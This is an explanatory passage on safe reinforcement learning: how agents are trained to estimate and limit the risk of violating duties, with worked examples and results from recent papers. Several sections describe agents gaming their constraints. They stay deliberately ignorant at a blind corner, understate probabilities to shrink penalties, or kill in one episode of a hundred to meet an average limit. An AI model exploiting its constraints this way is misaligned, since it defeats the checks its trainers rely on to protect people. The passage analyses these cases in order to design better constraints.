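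A trainer who adds up the values of $F_\pi$ can count the same risk more than once. Suppose a robot takes ten steps to reach and cross a road, and only the crossing is dangerous, with a 10% risk. If the robot is sure to cross, $F_\pi$ is 10% at every step, so the ten values add up to 100%, although the actual risk is only 10%. Adding up $\rho$ instead would miss harm that an act causes later. A better measure is how much an act raises the risk compared with the safest available act, assuming that the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. By this measure, if the robot can turn back at the kerb, the steps towards the road add nothing and the crossing adds 10%.

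The risk estimate also depends on the period it covers. Many risk functions give later violations less weight. This discounting underestimates the risk, though Geibel and Wysotzki found that it can stop the learning algorithm from oscillating. *EigenSafe* (2025) notes that without discounting or a time limit, the probability of staying safe forever is typically zero in every state, so it can't show which states are safer. A trainer can avoid both problems by predicting violations over a fixed period, such as one delivery.

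To learn what leads to violations, the network needs examples of them. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) first trained the network on recorded violations, some of which people can stage under supervision, and then let the robot practise. A second policy took over whenever the network predicted too high a risk. In simulation, the whole system achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method, and on a real robot it achieved 3 times as many. Staging violations works for a robot that bumps into obstacles but not for killings, so examples for the gravest duties have to come from simulations, accident records or human judgement.

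### Estimates that come with a measure of ignorance

A network outputs a risk estimate for any act, even one unlike anything in its training data. Suppose five networks estimate the risk of a left turn. If all five estimate 1%, the remaining uncertainty is about what other drivers will do. If four estimate 0% and one estimates 5%, the average is still 1%, but the disagreement shows that the networks lack data. More training could settle the disagreement, but it wouldn't make the other drivers predictable.

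Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, use this distinction in a simulated car at junctions without traffic lights. Five networks train on different random selections of past driving, and each predicts a whole range of possible returns $Z$ instead of only the average. If $M$ stands for the unknown true model of the traffic, the total variance splits into two parts:

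$$\mathrm{Var}(Z) = \mathbb{E}_M\left[\mathrm{Var}(Z \mid M)\right] + \mathrm{Var}_M\left(\mathbb{E}[Z \mid M]\right)$$

The first part of the uncertainty is randomness in the world, which Li and colleagues measure by the spread within each network's predictions. The second is uncertainty in the model itself, which they measure by how much the networks' predictions differ. They apply the same idea to a tail-risk measure that covers the worst quarter of outcomes. A safety filter then corrects the car's actions more strictly when total uncertainty is high.

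The car committed violations, such as collisions, in 4.5% of episodes, compared with 21.1% for SAC, a standard algorithm without a separate safety mechanism. In denser traffic the rates rose to 7.9% and 35.3%. Much of this improvement came from the filter, since a fixed filter that didn't use uncertainty had a violation rate of 4.6%. But with the fixed filter the car got stuck in 86.2% of episodes, so measuring uncertainty mainly allowed the car to keep moving without becoming more dangerous. The uncertainty measure covers the whole driving reward, including progress and smoothness, so it isn't a probability of breaching a duty.

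Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, come closer to what a risk penalty needs. Their risk function predicts the discounted probability of a future violation and, in the same pass, outputs three numbers, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, that describe how well past data support the prediction. Its ignorance about an act is

$$\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}$$

which shrinks as the evidence $\nu$ grows. A robot arm hands over to a recovery policy if either the predicted risk or the ignorance is too high. The labels come from the simulator's own records or, on the real robot, partly from people who mark failures.

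Shithil and Liu tested the predictions under familiar conditions and then changed the scene, for example by adding distracting objects. Balanced accuracy averages the share of unsafe runs the system flags and the share of safe runs it passes, so guessing scores 50%.

| Task | Balanced accuracy, familiar | Balanced accuracy, changed | Unsafe runs flagged, changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling a block from a stack | 93% | 80% | 73% |
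| Fitting a nut on a peg | 75% | 65% | 48% |
| Inserting a USB plug (real robot) | 84% | 74% | 57% |

The system had a higher balanced accuracy than the alternatives on every task, but on the nut task under changed conditions it missed about half the unsafe runs. One alternative flagged 55% of the unsafe runs there but raised more false alarms. During training, the system reduced unsafe events by 13.4% to 57.1% compared with an ordinary risk function that used the same recovery policy. Most of the gain came from measuring uncertainty. In the USB task, there were 35 unsafe events with the ordinary risk function, 32 when the new one was used without its uncertainty estimate, and 15 with the full system.

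On familiar USB runs, the average gap between the system's confidence and its accuracy was 0.07. That is good enough for this robot, which intervenes when predicted risk reaches 65%, but this average does not show whether the system could tell a risk of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 1,000. *EigenSafe* says more broadly that many learned risk functions are not calibrated to the actual probability of staying safe.

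### Violations too rare to count

Suppose an act has gone well $N$ times in a row. The highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with this record is the $p$ at which so long a clean run would have a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

If an event has not occurred in n trials, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its risk is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. A trainer would need about 30,000 trials without the event to show, at the same confidence level, that its risk is below 1 in 10,000. The 1,000 test runs that Geibel and Wysotzki used to check their tank controllers could at best rule out a risk above 0.3%.

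Each run of the USB task lasts up to 12 seconds, so 30,000 runs would take up to 100 hours, plus the time to reset the robot. A single violation in those runs would raise the bound to about 1.6 in 10,000, and the trainer would need roughly 47,000 runs in total to bring it back down. The bound would apply only to that policy in those conditions, and further training changes the policy.

A trainer can sometimes estimate a rare risk with fewer trials by splitting the event into parts. Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of the robot on 1 trip in 10,000, and the robot hits the pedestrian in one in five of those cases, so the risk is 1 in 50,000 per trip. The trainer can start every simulator run with a pedestrian stepping out, and 1,000 runs are then enough to estimate the one-in-five figure with a typical error of about 1.3 percentage points. The trainer still needs street records to know how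 often pedestrians step out, and this method misses any danger that nobody thought to simulate.

When there are too few trials, a cautious trainer might use the upper bound as the estimate, but this makes acts look dangerous merely because they are unfamiliar. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes this problem in drug safety, where regulatory guidance favours the $3/N$ rule and side effects that nobody has seen can be listed as more frequent than they are. If the robot's old route has caused 15 injuries in 30,000 trips, its estimated risk is 0.05%. A new route with 300 injury-free trips has an upper bound of 1%. A risk threshold of 0.1% would keep the robot on the old route even if the new one were safer, and the robot would never collect the evidence to show this.

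*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious bounds can backfire in this way when people use them to make decisions, and recommends using all available information instead. An engineer who thinks the new route resembles the old one could start as if they had already seen one injury in 2,000 trips. After 300 trips without an injury, the estimate would be 1 in 2,300. That estimate comes almost entirely from the engineer's judgement, and if that judgement is badly wrong, it takes thousands of trips to correct it.

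### Why agents find the underestimated risks

Even if estimates are right on average, the ones the agent acts on may be too low. Suppose the robot can choose among ten routes. Each has a true risk of 2%, but each estimate is equally likely to be 1% or 3%. The threshold is 1.5%, so the robot should not take any of them. But there is a 99.9% chance that at least one route has an estimate of 1%, and the robot will take it. Its risk penalty will be half what it should be until somebody corrects the estimate.

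Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, describe the same effect inside learned cost functions. If each estimate $\hat{Q}$ equals the true cost $Q$ plus random noise that averages zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_a \hat{Q}(s,a)\right] \le \min_a Q(s,a)$$

because choosing the lowest estimate favours acts whose noise happens to be negative. The recursion then passes the error back to earlier acts. Gao and colleagues compared the estimates of two established algorithms with the average cost over 1,000 episodes, and found that both consistently underestimated it during training.

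A common remedy is to train two networks and use the higher estimate, as Shithil and Liu do. In the example with ten routes, a route would then appear safe only if both estimates were too low, which happens a quarter of the time if the errors are independent. But at least one of the ten would still appear safe 94% of the time.

Gao and colleagues instead store the unsafe states that the agent has recently visited and add an extra cost to states that resemble them. This method reduced the bias to nearly zero and greatly reduced violations in simulated navigation and running tasks. Adding a fixed amount to every estimate worked less well, and adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3. But the memory of unsafe states helps only near places where the agent has already caused harm. Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing records where collecting unsafe experience would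 do too much damage, as in driving.

### Whose probabilities should count?

The agent and the trainer may know different things, so they may assign different risks to the same act. If the penalty uses the agent's own probabilities, the agent can sometimes gain by staying ignorant, as Ronnie does by not looking into his revolver.

Suppose the delivery robot reaches a blind corner, and there is a 2% chance that somebody is standing around the corner. If somebody is there, driving on is certain to injure them. The robot can look first. Looking itself doesn't lower its reward, but if the robot sees someone, it has to give up the delivery. The risk threshold is 5%, so the robot is allowed to drive on without looking. The table shows its average reward, with and without a sliding-scale penalty of 200 times the risk.

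| Value of the delivery | Don't look, threshold only | Don't look, threshold and sliding penalty | Look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6 | 9.8 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 996 | 980 |

With a threshold alone, the robot never looks. Adding the sliding penalty makes it look before an ordinary delivery, but not before one worth more than 200, the weight of an injury. Above that value, only the threshold would stop the robot if it saw somebody, so it does better by not looking. The incentive not to look is strongest when the benefits are large, which is when an absolute duty is supposed to matter most.

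The trainer could use its own probabilities instead. If a street camera shows somebody behind the corner, the trainer can treat the risk as 100% whether or not the robot looked. But a trainer who knows everything would assign every act a risk of either 0% or 100%. The risk penalty would then become an outcome penalty, which would also punish the robot for dangers it couldn't detect. A compromise is to use the risk that the robot would have estimated after every reasonable check. The robot then gains nothing by skipping those checks, but the designer has to decide which checks are reasonable.

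Using the agent's stated probabilities would also let the agent reduce its penalty by stating low ones. A separate risk function avoids this if the trainer rewards it only for accuracy. If the true risk is $p$ and the function predicts $q$, its average squared error is $p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$, which is lowest when $q = p$. The agent can still influence the estimate through what it observes and remembers. In the tank experiment, Geibel and Wysotzki note that an agent that knows only the time can't tell that its risk has risen, whereas one that remembers keeping the outlet shut can infer that the tank may overflow. If the trainer judged risk from the agent's memory alone, the agent that knows only the time would receive a smaller penalty for the same danger.

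## How are agents trained to keep risk within a limit?

Engineers usually keep an agent's risk within a limit by measuring how much unsafe behaviour its policy produces over many episodes and adjusting the policy until the amount is low enough. They also have to decide how to define the limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven kinds, from a limit on the average total per episode to one that the agent must meet at every step of every episode. Stricter limits usually make the agent safer but reduce its reward. Researchers developed most of these methods for tasks such as keeping robots upright or away from obstacles. When the methods are applied to duties, the more lenient limits allow actions that a duty would forbid.

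### Choosing a fixed penalty

The simplest method has no explicit limit. The trainer subtracts the cost, multiplied by a fixed weight, from the reward at each step, then trains the agent with an ordinary algorithm. If the cost is the estimated risk of violation, this is a sliding-scale risk penalty. The right weight is hard to find. A worst-case calculation gives a weight large enough to deter every forbidden act, but it is usually much larger than necessary.

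Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tried several weights on a simulated humanoid robot that had to squat without its base dropping below 0.4 metres. They trained the robot with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. With a well-chosen weight, PPO was about as safe and successful as their own method, which sets an explicit limit. But the right weight depended heavily on the task, and they saw no clear way to choose it in advance.

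They also trained a simulated drone to fly to a target among moving obstacles. The PPO drone lost reward for entering the safety margin around an obstacle and for being on course to enter it within half a second. This resembles a risk penalty, because a dangerous course reduced the drone's reward even if it turned away in time. The drone still gave up safety for a higher return, and increasing the penalties made training unstable.

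Another option is to penalise only the excess over a limit. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$, $J_C(\pi)$ its expected total cost and $b$ the limit, the trainer maximises

$$J(\pi) - w \max\bigl(0,\; J_C(\pi) - b\bigr)$$

For this to produce the same policy as an explicit limit, the weight $w$ must be at least the penalty per unit of cost that would be just enough to keep the agent at the limit. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) gives a condition of this kind, but a trainer rarely knows this penalty beforehand.

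Hazra and colleagues also object that such penalties start only once the agent is over the limit, which makes learning unstable near the boundary. They replace $\max(0, x)$, where $x$ is the policy's cost minus the limit, with a function that equals $x$ above the limit and $\alpha(e^{x/\alpha} - 1)$ below it. With $\alpha = 1$, a policy whose cost is 5 units below the limit gets a bonus of $0.99w$. The bonus falls to $0.86w$ at 2 units below, $0.39w$ at half a unit below, and zero at the limit. The agent therefore loses reward as it nears the limit but gains little by staying very far from it. Filtered Maximization also counts risks below the threshold against an act, but Hazra and colleagues' penalty depends on the average cost of the whole policy, so it can't single out one reckless act.

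### Letting the penalty adjust itself

Multiplier methods let the trainer state the limit and leave the weight to the algorithm. The weight $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier, is the price of a unit of cost, and the agent receives $r_t - \lambda c_t$ at each step. After each round of training, the algorithm measures the policy's average total cost and updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - b)\bigr)$$

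where $\eta$ is a step size. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, state the rule in this form. If the agent is over the limit, the price rises, and if it is under the limit, the price falls. Researchers have used the same approach to train language models to be helpful while limiting harmful answers.

If $c_t$ is the risk of violation, this is a proportional risk penalty, and the limit determines its size. Using actual violations for $c_t$ instead would not change the best policy, because the two have the same average.

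In the delivery robot example, the short route earns 2 more per trip than the long one and carries a 2% risk of injuring someone. Suppose the limit is 0.01 injuries per trip. At $\lambda = 100$ the two routes are equally good, because the expected penalty on the short route is $100 \times 0.02 = 2$. When $\lambda$ is lower, the robot always takes the short route and exceeds the limit by 0.01, and when it is higher, the robot always takes the long route and is 0.01 under the limit. With a step size of 500, $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 100 in 20 updates and then oscillates around 100 as the robot switches between routes. The best policy within the limit would take the short route on a random half of trips, but when training stops, the robot may be taking the same route every time.

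Learning is rarely this abrupt in practice, but Hazra and colleagues report that multiplier methods tend to oscillate, exceed their limits and depend heavily on their settings. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) used one such method to train agents with a limit of 10 on average cost. On two simulated navigation tasks, the agents had average costs of 15.5 and 19.7 after training.

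A multiplier also makes the penalty for violating a duty vary. The penalty falls, possibly to zero, when the agent has been more careful than the limit requires. This doesn't fit an absolute duty, which doesn't become weaker because the agent has recently complied with it.

### Limiting the worst cases

An agent can stay within a limit on average cost and still cause rare disasters. Many researchers instead limit the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. If $C$ is the total cost of an episode, $\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C)$ is the average of $C$ over the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of episodes.

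Suppose a robot runs ten episodes, and each episode's cost is the number of injuries weighted by severity. The costs, from lowest to highest, are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 6 and 20.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all episodes | 30 ÷ 10 | 3 |
| CVaR, worst half | (1 + 1 + 2 + 6 + 20) ÷ 5 | 6 |
| CVaR, worst fifth | (6 + 20) ÷ 2 | 13 |
| CVaR, worst tenth | 20 ÷ 1 | 20 |

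This policy meets a limit of 5 on the average but not on any of the three worst-case measures. Keswani and colleagues show that limiting the average constrains the worst cases only loosely. If costs can't be negative and their average is at most $b$, the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases can still average as much as $b/\varepsilon$. A limit of 5 on the average would therefore allow an average of 25 in the worst fifth.

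An algorithm can calculate CVaR without sorting the episodes, using the formula

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C) = \min_z \left( z + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\, C - z)\right] \right)$$

For the worst fifth of the ten episodes, $z = 2$ gives the minimum. Two episodes exceed it, by 4 and 18, so the result is $2 + 5 \times 22/10 = 13$, as before. Because the formula contains an ordinary average, a trainer can combine it with a multiplier and adjust $z$ during training.

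McCarthy and colleagues compared average and worst-case limits in a simple maze. The agent could reach its goal by a long path with a fixed cost of 4, or by a short path with a cost of 2 if unguarded and 20 if guarded. The limit was 5. The short path's average cost was 4.7 with a 15% chance of a guard and 3.8 with a 10% chance, so an average limit allowed it in both cases. But the worst 5% of trips on the short path each had a cost of 20, so a limit on those trips would rule it out. A multiplier method that limited only the average never settled on the long path in ten training runs.

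WCSAC, an established method that limits cost in the worst 5% of outcomes, learned to take the long path in 60% of runs when the chance of a guard was 15%, and in 30% when it was 10%. It could get stuck without taking either path. McCarthy and colleagues think it overestimated the cost of the long path and so didn't explore it enough to correct the estimate. Their own method, ORAC, explores optimistically by assuming a higher reward and a lower cost where its networks' estimates differ. It found the long path in 100% of runs when the chance of a guard was 15%, and in 80% when it was 10%. But optimism about cost is a dangerous way to explore if a violation would kill someone, and McCarthy and colleagues don't claim that ORAC is safe during training.

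In one of the navigation tasks, ORAC kept the average cost of the worst quarter of episodes to 10.0, exactly at the limit, compared with 31.0 for the method that limited average cost, and its reward was only 7% lower. In a harder task with moving obstacles, the worst quarter averaged 12.7, which was over the limit. In a third test, the agent controlled energy use in a building with occasional power cuts. ORAC kept the worst 5% of months within the comfort limit, but its reward was more than twice as far below zero as that of the method that limited the average.

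Keswani and colleagues apply the multiplier rule to CVaR by replacing $J_C(\pi)$ with the average cost of the worst recent episodes. Their method had the lowest cost in 7 of 10 simulated robot tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a common benchmark. In one of these, a four-legged robot had to run forward without exceeding a speed limit. The method's average cost was 3.6, compared with 10.6 for WCSAC, and it also earned more reward.

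In *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) apply CVaR to single steps instead of whole episodes. Optimized certainty equivalents are a family of risk measures that includes CVaR, and a trainer can calculate all of them with an extra variable like $z$. Their algorithm alternates between training the agent with PPO and adjusting the multiplier and this variable. They compared it with unconstrained PPO on four navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, with random noise added to the agent's actions and a cost of 1 for every unsafe step.

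| Task | Cost, PPO | Cost, Lee and colleagues | Reward, PPO | Reward, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.8 | 0 | 24.3 | 2.6 |
| Circle | 206.7 | 0 | 60.2 | 39.2 |
| Goal | 45.1 | 0 | 21.9 | 13.6 |
| Push | 38.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The agent gave up almost all its reward in the Button task but earned more than PPO in the Push task. Each of the zeros is an average over only ten episodes, and ten safe episodes are still reasonably compatible with a 26% chance that any given episode is unsafe. The method is also slow, because each adjustment of the multiplier requires a nearly optimal policy for the current settings.

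For some duties, a limit on CVaR is equivalent to a limit on the average cost. Suppose an agent breaches a duty at most once per episode, each breach costs 1, and the probability $p$ of a breach is below $\varepsilon$. The worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of episodes then includes every breach, so its average cost is $p/\varepsilon$. A limit of 0.1 on the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes is therefore the same as a 1% limit on the probability of a breach. The two limits differ when violations vary in number or severity, or when the cost is the risk the agent took, which can vary between episodes even if nobody is hurt.

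### Limiting the chance of any violation

A trainer can also limit the probability $\delta$ that an episode contains at least one violation. Wachi and colleagues note that this is hard to do directly, so most researchers limit something easier that implies it. The usual substitute is the expected number of violations. If $U_t$ is 1 when step $t$ is unsafe and 0 otherwise, then

$$P(\text{at least one unsafe step}) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t U_t\Bigr]$$

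because an episode with any unsafe steps adds at least 1 to the count. Keeping the expected count below $\delta$ therefore keeps the probability below $\delta$ too, but the reverse isn't true. Suppose a robot falls over in 1% of episodes and then lies on the ground for 100 steps. The chance of an unsafe episode is 1%, but the expected number of unsafe steps is 1. To bring that number down to 0.01, the robot would have to fall in only one episode in 10,000.

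Mestres and colleagues use this conversion. When they constrained the probability directly, learning tended to stall, possibly because the agent received too little information from each episode. So they spread the permitted probability, $\delta$, over the $n$ steps of an episode. Each safe step has a cost of $-\delta/n$ and each unsafe step a cost of $1 - \delta/n$, and the expected total must not exceed zero. The $-\delta/n$ terms add up to $-\delta$, so the expected number of unsafe steps can be at most $\delta$.

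For the humanoid robot, $\delta$ was 0.1. An episode lasted 10 seconds with 50 decisions a second, so each of the 500 steps had an allowance of 0.0002. The researchers used a discount factor of 0.99 because it worked better in practice, but this weakens the guarantee because unsafe steps late in an episode count for very little. For 500 steps with this discount factor, their formula for the maximum probability of an unsafe episode gives about 3, which guarantees nothing because no probability can exceed 1. They acknowledge that the robots behaved more safely than their guarantees imply.

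The drone's costs also included a small element of risk. A safe step earned less credit if the drone was heading towards an obstacle, based on its predicted position over the next half-second. This is the part of these experiments closest to Barrington's proposal, but its effect is tiny, since the cost of a safe step varied by at most 0.00005, while an unsafe step had a cost of almost 1.

Mestres and colleagues enforce the limit by checking each change to the policy that PPO proposes. They accept the change if it satisfies a condition designed to keep the policy within the limit, and otherwise replace it with the nearest change that satisfies it. This method needs no penalty weight. In simulation, the humanoid learned to walk with far fewer violations than under unconstrained PPO and eventually earned similar rewards. On the squatting task, the method was safer than PPO with a multiplier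 and performed about as well. It was safer and more successful than Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a widely used method from 2017. The trained policies worked on a real Unitree G1 humanoid and a real Crazyflie drone without further training. A 10% chance of squatting too low may be acceptable, but a duty not to kill would need a limit thousands of times stricter.

Strict limits are hard to enforce because violations become too rare to learn from. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) addresses this problem for a more general limit, under which the total cost $C$ may exceed some level $\ell$ in at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of episodes. In finance, this is a limit on value at risk. Of the ten made-up episodes, two cost more than 5, so the policy would satisfy the limit with $\ell = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$. It would still satisfy this limit if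 the worst episode had cost 200 instead of 20, because the limit doesn't depend on how far an episode's cost exceeds $\ell$.

An algorithm that counts the episodes over the level learns from only about 2 in every 100 when the limit is 2%. Tangri and Calliess use the average cost $\mu$ and its standard deviation $\sigma$ instead, which they can estimate from all the episodes. Cantelli's inequality states that, for any distribution with $\mu < \ell$,

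$$P(C \ge \ell) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (\ell - \mu)^2}$$

To bring the right-hand side down to 2%, $\ell$ has to be at least 7 standard deviations above the average. If costs followed a normal distribution, about 2 would be enough, but assuming this would have seriously underestimated the risk in the experiments. On one task, $\ell$ was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the average. The agents exceeded it in about one in 500 episodes, compared with about one in a billion under a normal distribution.

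Tangri and Calliess trained agents on three tasks with a 2% limit, repeating each test 30 times. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs as fast as it can on a limited battery. In PointGoal, a robot heads for a target while avoiding hazardous areas. In IcyLake, an agent crosses a grid with icy squares. The table gives the average chance of exceeding the permitted cost in the second half of training, followed by the reward.

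| Method | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 69.4%, 1321 | 51.2%, 69.0 | 30.8%, 1.00 |
| CPO, counting episodes over the level | 3.0%, 203 | 6.0%, 12.1 | 4.1%, 0.96 |
| CPO with a CVaR limit | 3.8%, 123 | 1.5%, 6.4 | 2.0%, 0.93 |
| Cantelli limit | 0.2%, 81 | 1.1%, 4.0 | 1.6%, 0.67 |

The Cantelli method was the most cautious on every task. It kept all 30 EcoAnt runs within the limit, and 87% of the runs on each of the other tasks. It also earned the least reward in this comparison, about 6% of what unconstrained PPO earned on EcoAnt and PointGoal. Much of that reduction came from the 2% limit, since CPO also earned far less reward than PPO and still exceeded the limit.

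The method's estimates are more reliable than counting only if the share of episodes with any cost is larger than the permitted fraction, here 2%, and the advantage grows with that share. A running robot always uses some battery, but an agent with a duty not to kill would nearly always have a cost of zero, and its rare violations would be as hard to learn from as before. If the cost were the estimated risk of each act, as Barrington's proposal suggests, almost every episode would provide information. The trainer would then limit the chance that accumulated risk exceeds a budget.

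### One certain violation in a hundred episodes

If a trainer limits an agent to 0.01 expected violations per episode, the agent can behave perfectly in 99 episodes, deliberately kill someone in the hundredth, and still satisfy the limit.

Training can favour such a policy. Suppose that in every episode the agent can either earn a reward of 100 by an act that is certain to kill someone, or decline and earn nothing. If it kills with probability $q$, its expected reward is $100q$ and its expected number of violations is $q$. The best policy within the limit is to kill with a probability of exactly 1%. If circumstances vary, the agent could stay within the limit without randomising, by killing only in the one episode in a hundred where killing earns the most reward.

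Barrington's thesis includes a principle called Forbidden Randomization: "Randomizing over forbidden acts is forbidden." If one act is forbidden and another is permitted, the agent may not toss a coin to choose between them and should perform the permitted one. Filtered Maximization breaks this principle, as the example of Ronnie's ten coins shows. Barrington doubts that any theory that lets benefits justify small risks can easily avoid breaking it, and finds this violation harder to justify than the violation of Independence.

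Reassessing the risk at the moment of acting, which blocks the simplest coin-tossing case, also helps here. Before the episode starts, the chance that the agent will kill someone is 1%. When it performs the act, the chance is 100%. Limits on averages and probabilities across episodes use the earlier figure, whereas a duty applies to the agent at the moment it acts. Wachi and colleagues describe limits that must hold with probability 1, and a trainer can apply these to the risk $\rho$ of each act:

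$$P\bigl(\rho(s_t, a_t) \le \theta\bigr) = 1 \;\text{ for every } t \qquad \text{or} \qquad P\Bigl(\sum_t \rho(s_t, a_t) \le B\Bigr) = 1$$

The condition on the left sets a risk threshold $\theta$ for every act, and the one on the right sets a risk budget $B$ for every episode. The agent that kills in one episode out of a hundred fails both, but it passes the more common tests:

| What the trainer limits | Limit | This agent | Allowed? |
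|---|---|---|---|
| Expected violations per episode | 0.01 | 0.01 | yes |
| Average violations in the worst tenth of episodes | 0.1 | 0.1 | yes |
| Chance of any violation in an episode | 1% | 1% | yes |
| Risk of each act, in every episode | 1% | 100% in one episode | no |
| Total risk, in every episode | 0.01 | 1 in one episode | no |

This works only if the cost measures the risk of a violation rather than actual violations. Requiring zero violations with probability 1 would again keep the agent from driving to the shops.

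These stricter limits stop the agent from choosing its own actions at random, but not from handing the revolver to a machine that acts on a coin toss. To prevent that, a trainer would have to forbid the act of setting up such a machine.

Existing software can limit the total cost of every episode, in some cases by adding the remaining budget to the agent's state. Wachi and colleagues find that methods that limit an episode's total usually aim to be safe only after training, while those that limit the cost of each step more often aim to be safe during training too. Both kinds need the trainer to supply the risk estimates. If the risk function assigns a 0.5% risk to an act that is certain to kill, a 1% threshold will let the agent perform it every time.

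## How are agents trained to put duties before other goals?

Engineers can train an agent to put duties first by having it estimate the violations and the reward that will follow from each act. The agent chooses the act with the fewest estimated violations and uses reward only to break ties. This method, called lexicographic reinforcement learning, is a trained version of the lexicographic ordering that keeps Gary at home, and it can fail in the same way. Recent work therefore makes the priority less strict or enforces duties by other means. In most of these systems the trainer penalises only violations, not the risk of them, although several of the trained agents still choose acts by that risk. Researchers call duties "norms", a term they use for anything from traffic rules to a ban on eating ghosts in Pac-Man.

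### Two estimates for every act

Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, trains an agent this way. The agent plays the puppet Pinocchio, who wants only reward, and a separate program called the judge plays his conscience, Jiminy Cricket. Training and choice work as follows:

1. After each act, the agent receives the usual reward, and the judge reports whether the act led to a violation.
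2. The agent uses the reward to update $Q(s,a)$, its estimate of the return from performing act $a$ in state $s$. It uses the judge's report to update $N(s,a)$, its estimate of how many violations will follow.
3. When it has to choose, it keeps only the acts with the lowest $N$.
4. Among those, it picks the act with the highest $Q$.

The update for violations is

$$N(s,a) \leftarrow N(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,v + N(s',a') - N(s,a)\,\right]$$

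where $v$ is 1 if a violation has just happened and 0 if not, $a'$ is the agent's choice in the next state $s'$, and $\alpha$ is a learning rate. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.05, the current estimate is 0.2 and the task ends after this act. A violation raises the estimate to 0.24, and a clean result lowers it to 0.19. These changes cancel out on average if one try in five ends in a violation, so $N$ settles near the true risk.

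The agent therefore takes risk into account when choosing an act, even though the judge reports only violations. A 20% risk of violation counts against an act even if the last few attempts caused none. But the agent has to commit violations to learn the risk, and the judge reports nothing when a risky act happens to cause no violation. Alcaraz designed the judge to evaluate only consequences so that people writing its rules don't have to argue about probabilities.

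In one of the thesis's examples, a driverless taxi is about to pick up a customer in a city with a speed limit of 50 km/h. Stopping in the road would bring a reward of 100 and driving on at 70 km/h a reward of 80, but each would break a traffic rule. Driving to a nearby parking space would bring a reward of 60 at 50 km/h, or 40 at 30 km/h. The taxi discards the first two options and drives to the parking space at 50 km/h. It would do the same even if the reward for stopping in the road were higher, which is why Alcaraz prefers two estimates to a penalty that a large enough reward could outweigh.

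### From strict priority to a threshold

Strict priority rejects an act for any difference in expected violations, however small. Some of these differences are only errors in estimates that haven't settled yet. Alcaraz therefore adds a tolerance, so that step 3 keeps every act whose expected violations are close enough to the lowest. The thesis illustrates this with three acts:

| Act | Expected violations | Expected reward |
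|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 |
| C | 0.2 | 15 |

Under strict priority, the agent chooses A. With a tolerance of 0.3, it keeps A and C, then chooses C for its higher reward. The tolerance works as a risk threshold. The agent accepts up to 0.3 extra expected violations for any gain in reward, but no more than that, however large the gain.

Within the tolerance, though, the agent ignores differences in risk. If a fourth act had an expected reward of 14.9 and 0.01 expected violations, the agent would still choose C. Gary has the same problem when he ignores small risks. Filtered Maximization avoids this problem.

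*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses a fixed limit and treats all acts within it as equally good. A limit of 0.3 also leads to C here. The fixed limit and the tolerance give different results when every act is risky. If the safest act has 0.5 expected violations and another has 0.7, a tolerance of 0.3 keeps both, while a fixed limit of 0.3 keeps only the safest. Both rules still leave the agent an act to choose, whereas Filtered Maximization leaves none when every act fails the filter.

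Alcaraz also suggests setting the tolerance as a percentage of the gap between the best and worst acts. At 10%, the tolerance in the example is 0.1, and the agent chooses A. But if an act with 5 expected violations became available, the tolerance would rise to 0.5 and the agent would switch to C. It is hard to see why adding a much worse option should make C permissible.

None of these rules limits accumulated risk. An agent that uses its full tolerance of 0.3 at each of ten decisions can incur three more expected violations than necessary. A fixed limit on $N$ covers all future violations but doesn't include risks the agent has already taken.

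### Deciding what counts as a violation

A trainer who penalises violations has to define when one has happened, which can be difficult even for ordinary traffic rules. Neufeld gives the example of a rule against proceeding at a red light, except to turn right when it is safe. For a program to apply this rule, the trainer must also specify that turning right counts as proceeding and that, say, coming within a metre of another object counts as unsafe.

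Neufeld writes such rules in a deontic logic, a formal language for obligations, permissions and prohibitions. At each step of training, a program translates the current state into this language, and a theorem prover checks whether the rules forbid the agent's action. If they do, the agent receives a fixed penalty on its violation estimate. The size of the penalty doesn't matter, because doubling it doubles every estimate and leaves their order unchanged. The trainer therefore doesn't have to find a large enough $M$.

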